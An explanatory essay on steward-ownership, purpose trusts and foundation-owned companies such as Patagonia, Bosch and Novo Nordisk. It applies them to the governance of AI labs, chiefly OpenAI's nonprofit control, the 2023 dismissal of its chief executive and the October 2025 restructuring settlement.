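# Steward-ownership, purpose trusts and foundation ownership as structures for AI companies

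## How Patagonia, Bosch and Novo Nordisk separate control from profit

Under steward-ownership, people tied to a company's purpose control it without a personal financial stake, and profits serve that purpose. The German engineering group Bosch and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk have worked roughly this way for decades, and the American clothing company Patagonia adopted the structure in 2022. It matters for artificial intelligence because OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, have each given a body with a public mission the power to choose directors.

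An ordinary share carries a vote and a claim on profits. Shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, and a large enough majority can rewrite the company's charter or sell the business. A founder who cares about something besides profit can write it into the charter, but it stays there only as long as that majority wants it to. An inheritance or a few funding rounds can give the majority to outside investors, who buy shares mainly for financial return.

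When Yvon Chouinard, Patagonia's founder, was planning the company's succession, the usual choices were a stock market listing or a sale to an investment fund or another company. In the letter Patagonia published to explain his decision, Chouinard wrote that a listing would have been a "disaster" because even well-meaning public companies come under too much pressure for short-term gain.

### The two principles

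The legal blog Transformative Private Law sets out two principles of steward-ownership. Control belongs to stewards, who have no economic interest in the company and run it in line with its mission. Profits serve the mission, which usually means the company reinvests them or gives them to charity. On a strict reading, investors get no distributions, while a looser reading allows them a capped return as fair payment for their money, as long as they have no control. The German Purpose Foundation introduced the term only a few years ago, but the practices are much older. The foundation that controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg dates from 1876.

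*Beyond Ownership As Usual* (Manelli, Pek and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition that the two principles leave implicit. Stewards cannot sell their control, and nobody can sell the company and pocket its assets. This separates a steward, who draws a salary and has nothing to sell, from a founder who keeps special voting shares. The founder may be just as devoted to the mission, but can sell the shares or leave them to heirs who are not.

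### Who holds the votes and who gets the money

The Chouinard family gave Patagonia away in September 2022, when it was worth about $3 billion and made about $100 million a year in profit. All the voting stock, 2% of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose rather than named people. The other 98%, which has no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that fights climate change and protects undeveloped land. Holdfast receives the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest. The trust can collect its 2% of any dividend, but Manelli and colleagues note that it can spend the money only on Patagonia's purpose.

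According to The NonProfit Times' *Patagonia Founder Transfers Ownership To Boost Climate Advocacy*, the trust decides who sits on the company's board and whether its charter changes. The family and a small group of close advisers run the trust, according to the Kenan Institute's *Is Patagonia's Yvon Chouinard a Stakeholder Capitalist or an Altruist?* Family members also oversee Holdfast. So the Chouinards gave up the money but kept much of the influence, and the structure has not yet been run by a generation of stewards who never knew the founder.

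Bosch also separates votes from profits. According to Manelli and colleagues, a charitable foundation, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, holds 92% of the rights to the company's profits, but it has no vote on who runs the company. An industrial trust, the Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, holds 93% of the votes and is managed by ten stewards, who receive no dividends. The Bosch family holds the remaining 8% of profit rights and 7% of votes. This pattern is common in Germany, which has at least 200 steward-owned companies.

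Unlike the other two companies, Novo Nordisk has shares that anyone can buy, which trade in Copenhagen and New York. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of a holding company, Novo Holdings, which controls the drug maker. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* put its stake at 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes. Its share of the votes is larger because Novo Nordisk has two classes of stock. According to the company's *Corporate governance* page, an A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share of the same face value. Novo Holdings has every A share, so the public can buy only B shares.

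Outside investors thus own most of Novo Nordisk and collect most of its dividends, with no cap. This fits the first principle well but the second only in part, because only the foundation's share of the profits serves a charitable purpose. That share is still large. Novo Holdings received 15.4 billion Danish kroner in 2025 from Novo Nordisk and its sister company Novonesis, and the foundation awarded 11.8 billion kroner in grants.

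The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board chooses its own new members, apart from some seats that employees fill. The foundation's *Articles of Association* require a two-thirds majority and set terms of one year. According to the foundation's *Board Competency Profile*, the chair answers to the board, and the Danish Business Authority, a government agency, supervises the foundation.

Novo Nordisk's shareholders elect its directors, except for four chosen by employees. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Ownership* page, published in October 2024, commits the foundation to nominating two directors and supporting an independent chair and a mostly independent board. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* statement for 2025, seven directors stepped down in November 2025 and shareholders elected four new ones, leaving only two independent directors among the five elected by shareholders. The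 new chair was not independent. By 2026, independent directors again held a majority of the shareholder-elected seats, five of eight. Novo Holdings had enough votes to decide the November election alone, so the foundation's earlier restraint had been voluntary.

### How far extra votes stretch

Shares with extra votes let an owner sell most of a company and keep control, up to a point. In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, a foundation holds 25 shares with ten votes each, and investors hold 75 with one vote each. The foundation has 250 of the 325 votes, or 77%, while owning 25% of the capital.

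Now the company needs money and sells 100 new one-vote shares to investors. The foundation still has its 250 votes, but investors have 175, and the foundation's 12.5% of the capital gives it 59% of the vote. If the company goes on selling until investors hold 250 shares, the two sides are level at 250 votes each. The foundation then owns 25 shares out of 275, which is one eleventh, or 9.1%. Below that it has lost control. In general, if the foundation holds a fraction *c* of the capital, its fraction of the votes is

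10*c* / (10*c* + 1 − *c*) = 10*c* / (1 + 9*c*),

and this equals one half exactly when *c* is 1/11.

Novo Nordisk is near the top of this range. In November 2024, its A shares made up 24.07% of the capital and 76.02% of the votes, so the company could grow its capital to more than two and a half times its present size by selling only B shares, all to other investors, before the foundation lost its majority of the votes. But the foundation has decided to keep at least 25.5% of the capital as well as that majority. It holds 28.1% of the capital, so the company could issue new shares equal to about a tenth of the existing ones before the foundation had to start buying too. The foundation's articles require its board to build up reserves for such purchases.

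The articles also forbid any sale of the A shares, with one exception. If the board judges that Novo Nordisk must raise capital or merge to remain internationally competitive, the foundation may give up its controlling interest, provided two thirds of its board agree and the Danish foundation authority consents. Changing the foundation's purpose requires a unanimous board, which is a stricter test than the one for giving up control. The drafters evidently expected that a shortage of capital might one day force the foundation to give up control.

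Two other kinds of share avoid the one-eleventh problem, because their power does not depend on counting votes. A veto share (often called a "golden share" in the literature) has no claim on profits, but its holder can block a sale of the company or a change to its ownership structure. Issuing more ordinary shares does not weaken the veto. Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company, has given a veto share to a nonprofit, the Guardian Share Company. Sharetribe, a Finnish software firm, moved to steward-ownership in 2018 and placed its veto share with a foundation. Its active stewards hold voting shares with no economic rights, investors hold non-voting shares, and the company uses its annual profits to buy the investors out gradually at a price fixed in advance.

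However, a veto holder can only block decisions. It cannot dismiss a chief executive, and in the usual design it uses the veto only when someone tries to dismantle the ownership structure. A company could therefore keep that structure intact and still gradually drift from its mission.

A director-electing share goes further by letting its holder choose directors regardless of how much of the company's capital the share represents. OpenAI's Class N share and Anthropic's Class T share are examples. On paper, a holder with 0.1% of the capital or less can appoint a majority of the board. The weak point then becomes the company's charter. If other shareholders can amend the clause that grants this right, the holder's control depends on how large a majority they need to do so.

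### What the law allows

Denmark has about 1,400 enterprise foundations, the legal term there for foundations that own businesses. Manelli and colleagues report that the companies they control account for roughly 60% of the value of the domestic stock market. The rules for these foundations grew out of their failure to pay out the money they accumulated. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) cites a government survey from 1982 in which 64.4% of them had paid out nothing that year.

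Danish law now requires a foundation to draw a reasonable income from its business and to spend a reasonable amount on its purposes. At least a third of its board must be independent of the founder and the founder's family. The supervising authority can demand information, investigate and remove board members. In one case it found that a company had paid out only 6% of its surplus, and only half of that had gone to the foundation's stated purposes. The foundation defended this by citing business investment and the company's own donations. The authority rejected the argument and told the foundation to use its power as a shareholder.

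Such an authority cannot overrule the company's business decisions. It can check fairly easily whether money reached a charity, but it is much harder for it to supervise whether a firm makes its products responsibly. Eldar and Ørberg expect public oversight to help mainly when a company has largely abandoned its social mission.

US tax law makes Novo Nordisk's ownership structure hard to copy. Under rules Congress passed in 1969, a private foundation, meaning a charity that depends on one donor or a few, generally can't hold more than 20% of a business's voting stock. If it doesn't sell the excess in time, it faces a tax of up to 200% of the excess's value. Lawmakers worried that rich families would use tax-exempt foundations to keep control of their companies while little went to charity.

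There are two exceptions, and neither suits a company that needs a lot of outside capital. The first, named after Newman's Own, a food company that gives away its profits, lets a foundation own a business outright if the foundation has all the votes, the business hands over all its net operating income, and the donor's family does not control both the foundation and the business. Such a business can't take outside investors and has little money left for growth. The second exception covers program-related investments, which a foundation makes chiefly to advance its charitable purpose, not to earn income. The foundation must track how the company spends the money and report on it to the tax authorities, which many foundations decide isn't worth the trouble.

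The law classes charities with broader funding as public charities and lets them control businesses with few restrictions and little monitoring. OpenAI's nonprofit took this route. Eldar and Ørberg find the difference in treatment hard to justify. They think regulators have focused on donors' influence when influence from investors in the business is the greater danger, and that a donor with no stake in the company usually wants the same thing as the charity.

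Purpose trusts can also separate control from profit. A trust ordinarily needs beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. In 2008 Delaware, whose law governs many American companies, passed a statute permitting perpetual trusts with a non-charitable purpose and no identifiable beneficiary. A founder can now put a company's voting shares in such a trust and send the profits elsewhere, as at Patagonia. Because Holdfast plays no part in managing the clothing business, the tax authorities treat its dividends as passive income and do not tax them. At least 50 American companies belong to purpose trusts, including the produce distributor Organically Grown Company. These trusts face less supervision than a Danish foundation would. No rule requires a structure like Patagonia's to pay anything to the charity, and no agency is responsible for checking that the trustees follow the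 purpose.

American founders can also form a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those affected and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty helps directors justify turning down a profitable but harmful plan, but ordinary stockholders still elect the directors, collect the profits and can agree to sell the company. Manelli and colleagues find that benefit corporations, the family of legal forms that includes the PBC, lack both features of steward-ownership because they neither separate votes from profits nor lock the company's assets. Patagonia was already a benefit corporation when Chouinard looked for a stronger structure.

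### Two reasons for a charity to control a company

*Is It Really About Purpose?*, by Eldar and Ørberg, argues for distinguishing two arrangements with different aims that some scholars treat as a single family of purpose-driven businesses. In one, a nonprofit controls a company for the money it earns and spends that money on good works. Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Rolex belong here. They sell insulin, beer and watches much as their competitors do, and their foundations pursue the social mission through grants. A controlling owner can also call for a dividend in a bad year, which an owner of scattered minority stakes cannot.

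In the other arrangement, the business itself is supposed to pursue a social aim, and the nonprofit is supposed to hold it to that aim even when that costs money. The Greyston Foundation owns Greyston Bakery in the United States, which hires people without interviews or background checks. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies the safety of ships and energy installations, belongs to a foundation with a safety mission. Eldar and Ørberg count the responsible development of AI among such social aims.

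The two arrangements go wrong in different ways. When the company exists to earn money for the nonprofit, the nonprofit may hoard that money or let managers reinvest it all in growth. Outside investors do limited harm here, because they and the nonprofit both want the company to be profitable, even if they disagree about when to take dividends. When the company has a social aim of its own, the danger is mission drift, in which profit displaces that aim, and outside investors push the company in that direction. Eldar and Ørberg argue that the nonprofit's majority of votes may not count for much if the company cannot survive without the investors' money. It is also harder to verify that the company is pursuing its aim. An inspector can count the workers a bakery hires or the loans a community lender makes, but there is no comparable count for whether a company develops AI responsibly.

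Patagonia earns money for Holdfast, and its trust has to ensure that it makes clothes in a way that limits environmental damage. These goals can conflict, since money spent on cleaner production doesn't go to Holdfast. But both owners have an environmental mission, and Patagonia has no outside investors.

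## What foundation-owned companies have achieved, and how AI labs differ

*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) reviews the international evidence and concludes that foundation-owned companies mostly keep up with their competitors, although economic theory predicts that they should do badly. Nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company does well, no outsider can buy the company and replace poor managers, and the board usually picks its own members.

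### Profits, survival and risk

Most of the evidence is Danish. An early study by Thomsen drew on Denmark's 300 largest non-financial companies between 1982 and 1992. Foundation-owned companies did not differ significantly from investor-owned and family-owned ones in return on assets, return on equity or sales growth, and their earnings were steadier. Thomsen and Caspar Rose later studied 171 companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange from 1996 to 1999, 20 of them under a foundation's majority control. After adjusting for risk, shareholders in those 20 did about as well as shareholders in the other companies.

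A later study covered all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012, including many small ones. The large ones earned higher returns on assets than other large companies, but the small ones earned lower returns than other small companies. Foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year, while other companies grew by 6.7%. At those rates, a foundation-owned company would grow by about 75% over twelve years, while another company would more than double in size.

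Results from other countries are mixed. In Sweden, 26 listed companies with large foundation owners invested as profitably as companies with other dominant owners, and more profitably than companies with scattered shareholders. One German study found a significantly lower return on equity. Another tracked share prices after 52 announcements that a foundation was changing its stake, and found that prices rose when foundations reduced their stakes but did not fall significantly when they bought more. Thomsen's review also includes failures. Local politicians dominate the boards of the Italian foundations that own banks, and those banks have more bad loans and thinner capital than others.

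*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared their survival with that of about 50,000 other companies. It estimated that a foundation-owned company has a 30% chance of surviving past the age of 40, against 10% for the others. The paper counts a company that disappears in a merger as not surviving, even if it was thriving. The foundation-owned companies were also much bigger, with an average of 817 employees compared with 38. They still closed or merged less often in a comparison limited to large companies, but not in a comparison with family-owned companies.

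Low debt probably helps foundation-owned companies survive. Equity financed 52% of their assets, against 42% at other companies. Lenders seem to value this caution. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a study of 411 listed companies in several countries between 2003 and 2021. According to *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform?* (Thomsen, 2026), a research summary for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary, the study found that foundation-owned companies had better credit ratings and borrowed at better rates, with fewer conditions and less collateral. Thomsen, who wrote or co-wrote much of the research in this small field, advises treating it with some skepticism.

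Some foundations govern better than others. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, start from the puzzle that many successful companies have long been under the complete control of a self-appointing board. Their data covered 121 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). In an earlier working paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, they found that companies did better when the foundation kept more distance from them, for example by having separate boards. They suggest that distance makes the foundation's directors view the company as an outside owner would. But according to Thomsen's 2026 summary, the 2021 article found that the best-run companies have foundations that take an active part through seats on the company's board. Both could be true if a foundation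 does best when only a few of its members sit on the company's board.

### What selection could explain

A founder has to build a valuable company before donating it, which Thomsen and colleagues estimate might typically take 30 years. Their survival figures therefore leave out companies that failed before the founder could donate them, while the comparison group includes early failures. To address this, they also compared only companies that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

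This accounts for early failures but not for the founder's choice to use a foundation. A founder is more likely to put a company in a foundation if it is cautious, low in debt and built to last, and such a company might have lasted anyway. The paper includes the caveat that causation could run partly in this direction.

A more telling test is to follow companies as they switch to foundation ownership. One study in Thomsen's 2018 review compared such companies with similar ones that did not switch and found no significant effect on performance. This suggests that the foundations mostly took over companies that were already good, though they apparently did no harm.

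This is only mildly reassuring for an AI lab. The research mainly concerns established companies, and Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits businesses that can pay for much of their own expansion. Good profits and a long life are also not evidence that a company kept to a mission when doing so was expensive.

### What owners have done with their control

The Novo Nordisk Foundation probably had commercial reasons for the change of directors in November 2025, judging by its objectives. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that the first is to give the company's business and research a stable basis. The others are to support medical research, diabetes hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which need dividends. A foundation with these aims has good reason to replace directors it considers bad for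 the business, but little reason to make a board give up profit.

The Hershey Trust, which controls the American chocolate maker, once tried to give up control. Milton Hershey put the company into the trust in 1918 to support a school for orphan boys, and the company has had public shareholders since 1927. According to Kurie's *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*, the trust has about 80% of the votes and 28% of the equity. It is not obliged to keep this stake, and in 2002 the trustees voted to sell because they worried that the school depended too heavily on one company.

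The obvious buyer was Wrigley, a competitor in Chicago. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and campaigned to "Derail the Sale". Pennsylvania's attorney general, who oversees the state's charities and was then running for governor, asked a local court to stop the sale. The court agreed that it would harm the public interest. The trustees abandoned the sale, several resigned, and Pennsylvania changed its rules so that the attorney general must review any future sale.

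Shareholders and the school may well have lost out as a result. Fried and Reiter cite a 2008 study by the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff as showing that the trust's control imposed agency costs, which are losses that arise when the people in charge don't bear the consequences of their decisions. The attorney general objected on the grounds of harm to the public, and the campaign centred on local jobs, although the trust's purpose is to support the school. Outside supervision therefore preserved the trust's control, but partly for the sake of people the trust was not set up to serve.

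### Ben & Jerry's

Neither Hershey nor Novo Nordisk gave its controlling owner a mission likely to cost investors much money. Fried and Reiter think the closer precedent for an AI lab is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company with a history of progressive activism.

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share control with an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. They were primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and they could block a trademark licence if they reasonably judged that it would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides kept their disagreements private. The directors say that in 2008 they stopped Unilever from closing a factory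 in Vermont.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors decided to end sales in the West Bank and other territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. The company announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. Its chief executive also promised to stay in Israel through "a different arrangement", but the directors publicly disowned that promise. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so Fried and Reiter argue that leaving the territories meant leaving Israel altogether.

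At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by permanently transferring to Zinger the rights needed to sell Ben & Jerry's under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories. The directors sued Unilever over the transfer, settled that December, and sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement.

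Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent board, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

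Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble" because the directors harmed Unilever's investors and also defeated their own aim, since a licensee whose contract was about to run out now owns the business permanently. They generalize from this case to "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors and choose their own successors. The usual criticism of such guardians is that they will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and a goal like benefiting society is too vague to base incentives on. They count OpenAI's brief dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 as a second case.

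Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes. The directors give a different account in their court filings, saying the decision fell within their responsibility for the social mission and Unilever had no right to transfer the Israeli business. They also accuse Unilever of speaking for Ben & Jerry's against their wishes, blocking its posts about Israel, withholding their pay and threatening to dismantle the board. Unilever denied the claims in the 2024 lawsuit. In March 2024 an arbitrator had found that Unilever acted reasonably in refusing to fund two charities Mittal had chosen.

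The harm to investors is also hard to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had just published disappointing results, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices.

The outcome does support their second charge, that the directors defeated their own aim. But this may have happened because the directors had too little power. They could refuse a licence, but Unilever ran the company and transferred the Israeli business over their objections. Someone designing an AI lab's structure could just as well conclude that guardians need control over the company's assets and its chief executive.

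### How far the comparison reaches AI labs

The owners of Hershey and Novo Nordisk need profits, but a safety mission may require a company to delay or abandon a lucrative product. Fried and Reiter therefore think the long peace between owners and investors at those companies should not reassure anyone investing in OpenAI.

One reply is that the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so it too has a use for profits. This makes a clash with investors less likely, but only because it gives the foundation a reason to side with them. A better reply is that foundation-owned companies seem to accept some costs that other companies avoid. Thomsen's 2026 summary reports that listed foundation-owned companies get higher environmental and social ratings than comparable companies and keep up their efforts through economic crises. Danish foundation-owned companies also pay higher wages.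 But good pay can help a business keep staff, and none of this is as costly as withholding a leading AI model.

AI labs also differ in their use of outside money. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors with a claim on control, whereas Anthropic raised $30 billion in one funding round in February 2026. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that funders can have power without votes. Venture capital funds pay in stages, so a start-up running out of cash has to keep them happy. Large technology companies have further power over AI start-ups because they also supply computing power. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups.

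Weiss shows how even a perfectly public-spirited steward could give way to pressure from an investor. Suppose a product is worth 5 to society, and a safety feature would raise that to 15 but make it less profitable. The investor threatens to cut off funding, which would kill the company, unless it releases the product now, without the feature. The steward agrees, because 5 is better than nothing. If the product is instead worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the steward lets the company die. Compared with releasing the product with the feature, society loses 10 in the first case and 5 in the second, although the steward made the best available choice both times. A steward who refused to accept any risk could resist the pressure, but would also block products that do more good than harm.

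This kind of pressure is strongest on a young company with few sources of money. A listed company can sell shares to many buyers, and no single one can close it down by refusing. Hershey's trust has kept control alongside public shareholders for almost a century, so a mission owner can take outside capital and stay in control. Anthropic's investors also put in their $30 billion with its trust already in place, though they knew that a large enough majority of stockholders could override it. But AI labs, unlike Hershey, have to buy computing power on this scale, often from companies that also invest in them. In a 2026 summary, Thomsen names limited access to equity as the main weakness of foundation ownership, and an AI lab needs far more equity than Hershey does.

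Even a lab that resists its investors may achieve little if its competitors carry on. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into whatever business a restrained company gives up, and that company's engineers can take an abandoned project elsewhere. Anthropic used to pause work on a model it classed as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

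How much this matters depends on the lab's lead over its rivals and on what the lab gives up. If rivals are a year behind, holding back a dangerous model delays the danger by up to a year, which may give governments and people building defences useful time. Holding it back achieves almost nothing if the lead is only a week. However, many safety decisions do not involve abandoning a product. The feature in Weiss's example makes the product somewhat less profitable, but the company can still sell it, and customers may have little reason to leave.

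## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the alternatives proposed to it

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former employees, academics and advocacy groups, donors gave $130.5 million, but OpenAI expected to need billions for computing power. In 2019 it therefore created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money.

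### The 2019 structure and the two principles

Formally, the structure met the first principle of steward-ownership. The nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed the company, and its board chose its own members. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission first, even if they lost their whole stake.

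The second principle fits less well, because investors and employees could earn a capped return, and the nonprofit would own everything above the cap. The looser reading of steward-ownership allows this if the cap amounts to fair payment for the investors' money. Transformative Private Law calculated in December 2023 that Microsoft, which had invested about $11 billion, could collect up to $1.1 trillion, assuming a cap of 100 times its entire investment. OpenAI had announced that multiple for its first round of investors and expected lower ones later. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details when it dropped the caps. The $1.1 trillion figure is therefore unreliable, though even a tenth of it would be a large sum for one investor to collect before the surplus went to the nonprofit.

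The structure also had no veto share or similar lock, so the nonprofit's board could try to dismantle it. The only outside check came from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it holds charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

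### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman with little explanation. Most employees threatened to leave for a new AI team at Microsoft. Within days the board reinstated Altman, new directors replaced most of the old ones, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board.

Nobody had disputed the board's legal power to dismiss its chief executive. But the employees could leave, and Microsoft already had the right to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, so together they could have rebuilt much of the business outside the nonprofit's control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues from this case that a company can deny investors control and still drift towards profit, because it depends on key employees and on the firms that supply its money and computing power.

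OpenAI's structure had made this more likely. It kept most directors free of financial interests but gave staff a stake similar to start-up equity, so many of the people the board needed had a reason to prefer growth.

Transformative Private Law puts more of the blame on how the board acted. The number of non-executive directors had fallen from eight to four, nobody seemed to know how they had been appointed, and they had no organized support among employees or investors. A board that explained itself might have kept more of the staff. But it would still have needed their agreement much more than a foundation that owns breweries or insulin factories needs its employees' agreement.

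### Repairs from advocates of steward-ownership

Transformative Private Law suggested three changes. Stewards should come from several groups, such as employees and customers, with one person representing humanity. Profit caps should be low enough that investors do not gain too big a stake. An independent institution should hold a veto share. Stewards with allies among the staff might have fared better in November 2023. A veto share would not have helped then, because nobody was trying to change the ownership structure, but it could have mattered a year later, when OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control.

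The Purpose Foundation's *Open Content* library includes a three-article series on OpenAI. The third article, from January 2024, used Sam Altman's dismissal to argue for designing governance, financing and stewardship deliberately.

*To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit* (Kelly 2025) proposed "mission shares" for OpenAI. Mission stewards would hold these shares, which would carry extra votes and not be for sale, and would need a majority of the board seats. Kelly, a fellow at the Democracy Collaborative, an American research group, based the model on The New York Times, which has public shareholders and a separate class of controlling shares. However, an AI lab sells far more new stock than a newspaper, so the mission shares could lose their voting majority, as Novo Nordisk's A shares could, unless they carried a fixed right to choose directors.

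The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* recommends that AI companies in general have either a perpetual purpose trust as the parent company or a veto share held by an outside organization. A council of experts and members of the public could also hold a board seat or advise under contract. Employees could gain influence too, as at the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks, which gave its staff shares with ten votes each. But *Shared Code* warns that well-paid employees may not act in the public interest, which fits what happened at OpenAI.

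Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan to put OpenAI under a perpetual purpose trust. *Shared Code* notes several obstacles, including that a company under such a trust usually needs positive cash flow before it can take on debt or equity, that investors are wary of the structure, and that a company adopting it late may have to overcome powerful opponents. OpenAI would also have lost supervision by the attorneys general, who do not oversee a purpose trust like Patagonia's.

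### The fight over nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund work in health care, education and science. OpenAI defended the plan by arguing that its competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary equity. Some of its investors had also secured the right to withhold money, or to get it back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

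The letter Not For Private Gain asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan in April 2025. Its signatories included the economist Oliver Hart and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, both Nobel laureates. They argued that OpenAI's purpose is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it, so its market success serves that purpose only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead. The best reason to think so, they argued, was OpenAI's legal duty to humanity, which the plan would remove. On this view, no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. The letter compares the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

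This argument is strong on what the nonprofit was for but weaker on what its control had achieved. The letter accuses OpenAI of rushing safety tests and breaking a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to a safety team. If true, both happened while the nonprofit was in control.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that it would remove the profit caps. It said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many competitors. Ten days later, OpenAI told California's attorney general in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that a separate petition from nonprofits and labour leaders rested on "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

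Some of the April signatories replied in a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), that the power to choose directors would not be enough, because a PBC's directors must balance the mission against stockholders' returns, whoever elects them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit first in a decision, their replacements would have the same duty and might have to make the same decision. Only large stockholders can sue to enforce a Delaware PBC's mission, and the letter found no reported case in which any had succeeded. It therefore asked for a charter that puts the mission above all other interests, and for either stronger nonprofit powers or another independent enforcer.

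### The October 2025 settlement

The attorneys general accepted the restructuring in October 2025 in return for 20 concessions. The company became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the right to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.

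The Foundation's own board can give up the Class N stock. It must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. This notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto.

Other stockholders also have some power over the directors. Not For Private Gain, citing the PBC's charter, reports that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26% of the common stock at the time of the settlement. If every share has one vote, removing a director over the Foundation's opposition would take about 90% of the other stockholders' votes (66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points). If later share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, it would take about 78%. The Foundation would still appoint the replacements,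 so the other stockholders could remove a director for being too cautious but could not choose the successor.

The settlement partly addresses the objection about directors' duties. On safety and security issues, PBC directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The usual balancing applies to everything else, including lobbying. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

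OpenAI removed the profit caps, and in exchange the Foundation received its 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. The warrant pays out if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation, and so its safety committee, a reason to favour speed.

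A simplified calculation shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a total of *V*, and that under the old caps investors and employees could take the first *K*. The nonprofit would have received *V* − *K*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *K*. With a 26% stake it receives 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when

*V* − *K* = 0.26*V*, so *V* = *K* / 0.74 ≈ 1.35*K*.

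The nonprofit is better off with the stake than it would have been under the caps only below that point. The warrant raises the break-even point by an unknown amount. The Foundation gave up most of the money in the scenario the caps were designed for, in which AGI makes its owner richer than any company in history. In return, it gets a large sum if OpenAI is merely very successful.

| Plan | Who holds control | What happens to profit | Who could undo it |
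|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 structure | Nonprofit's board | Capped returns, then the nonprofit | Nonprofit's board, if the attorneys general did not stop it |
| Transformative Private Law | Stewards from several groups | Lower caps | Nobody without the veto holder's consent |
| Collective Intelligence Project | A purpose trust, or ordinary owners subject to a veto share | No cap proposed; possible profit-sharing with employees | Not specified |
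| OpenAI's December 2024 plan | PBC's directors and stockholders | Goes to stockholders, including the nonprofit | Stockholders |
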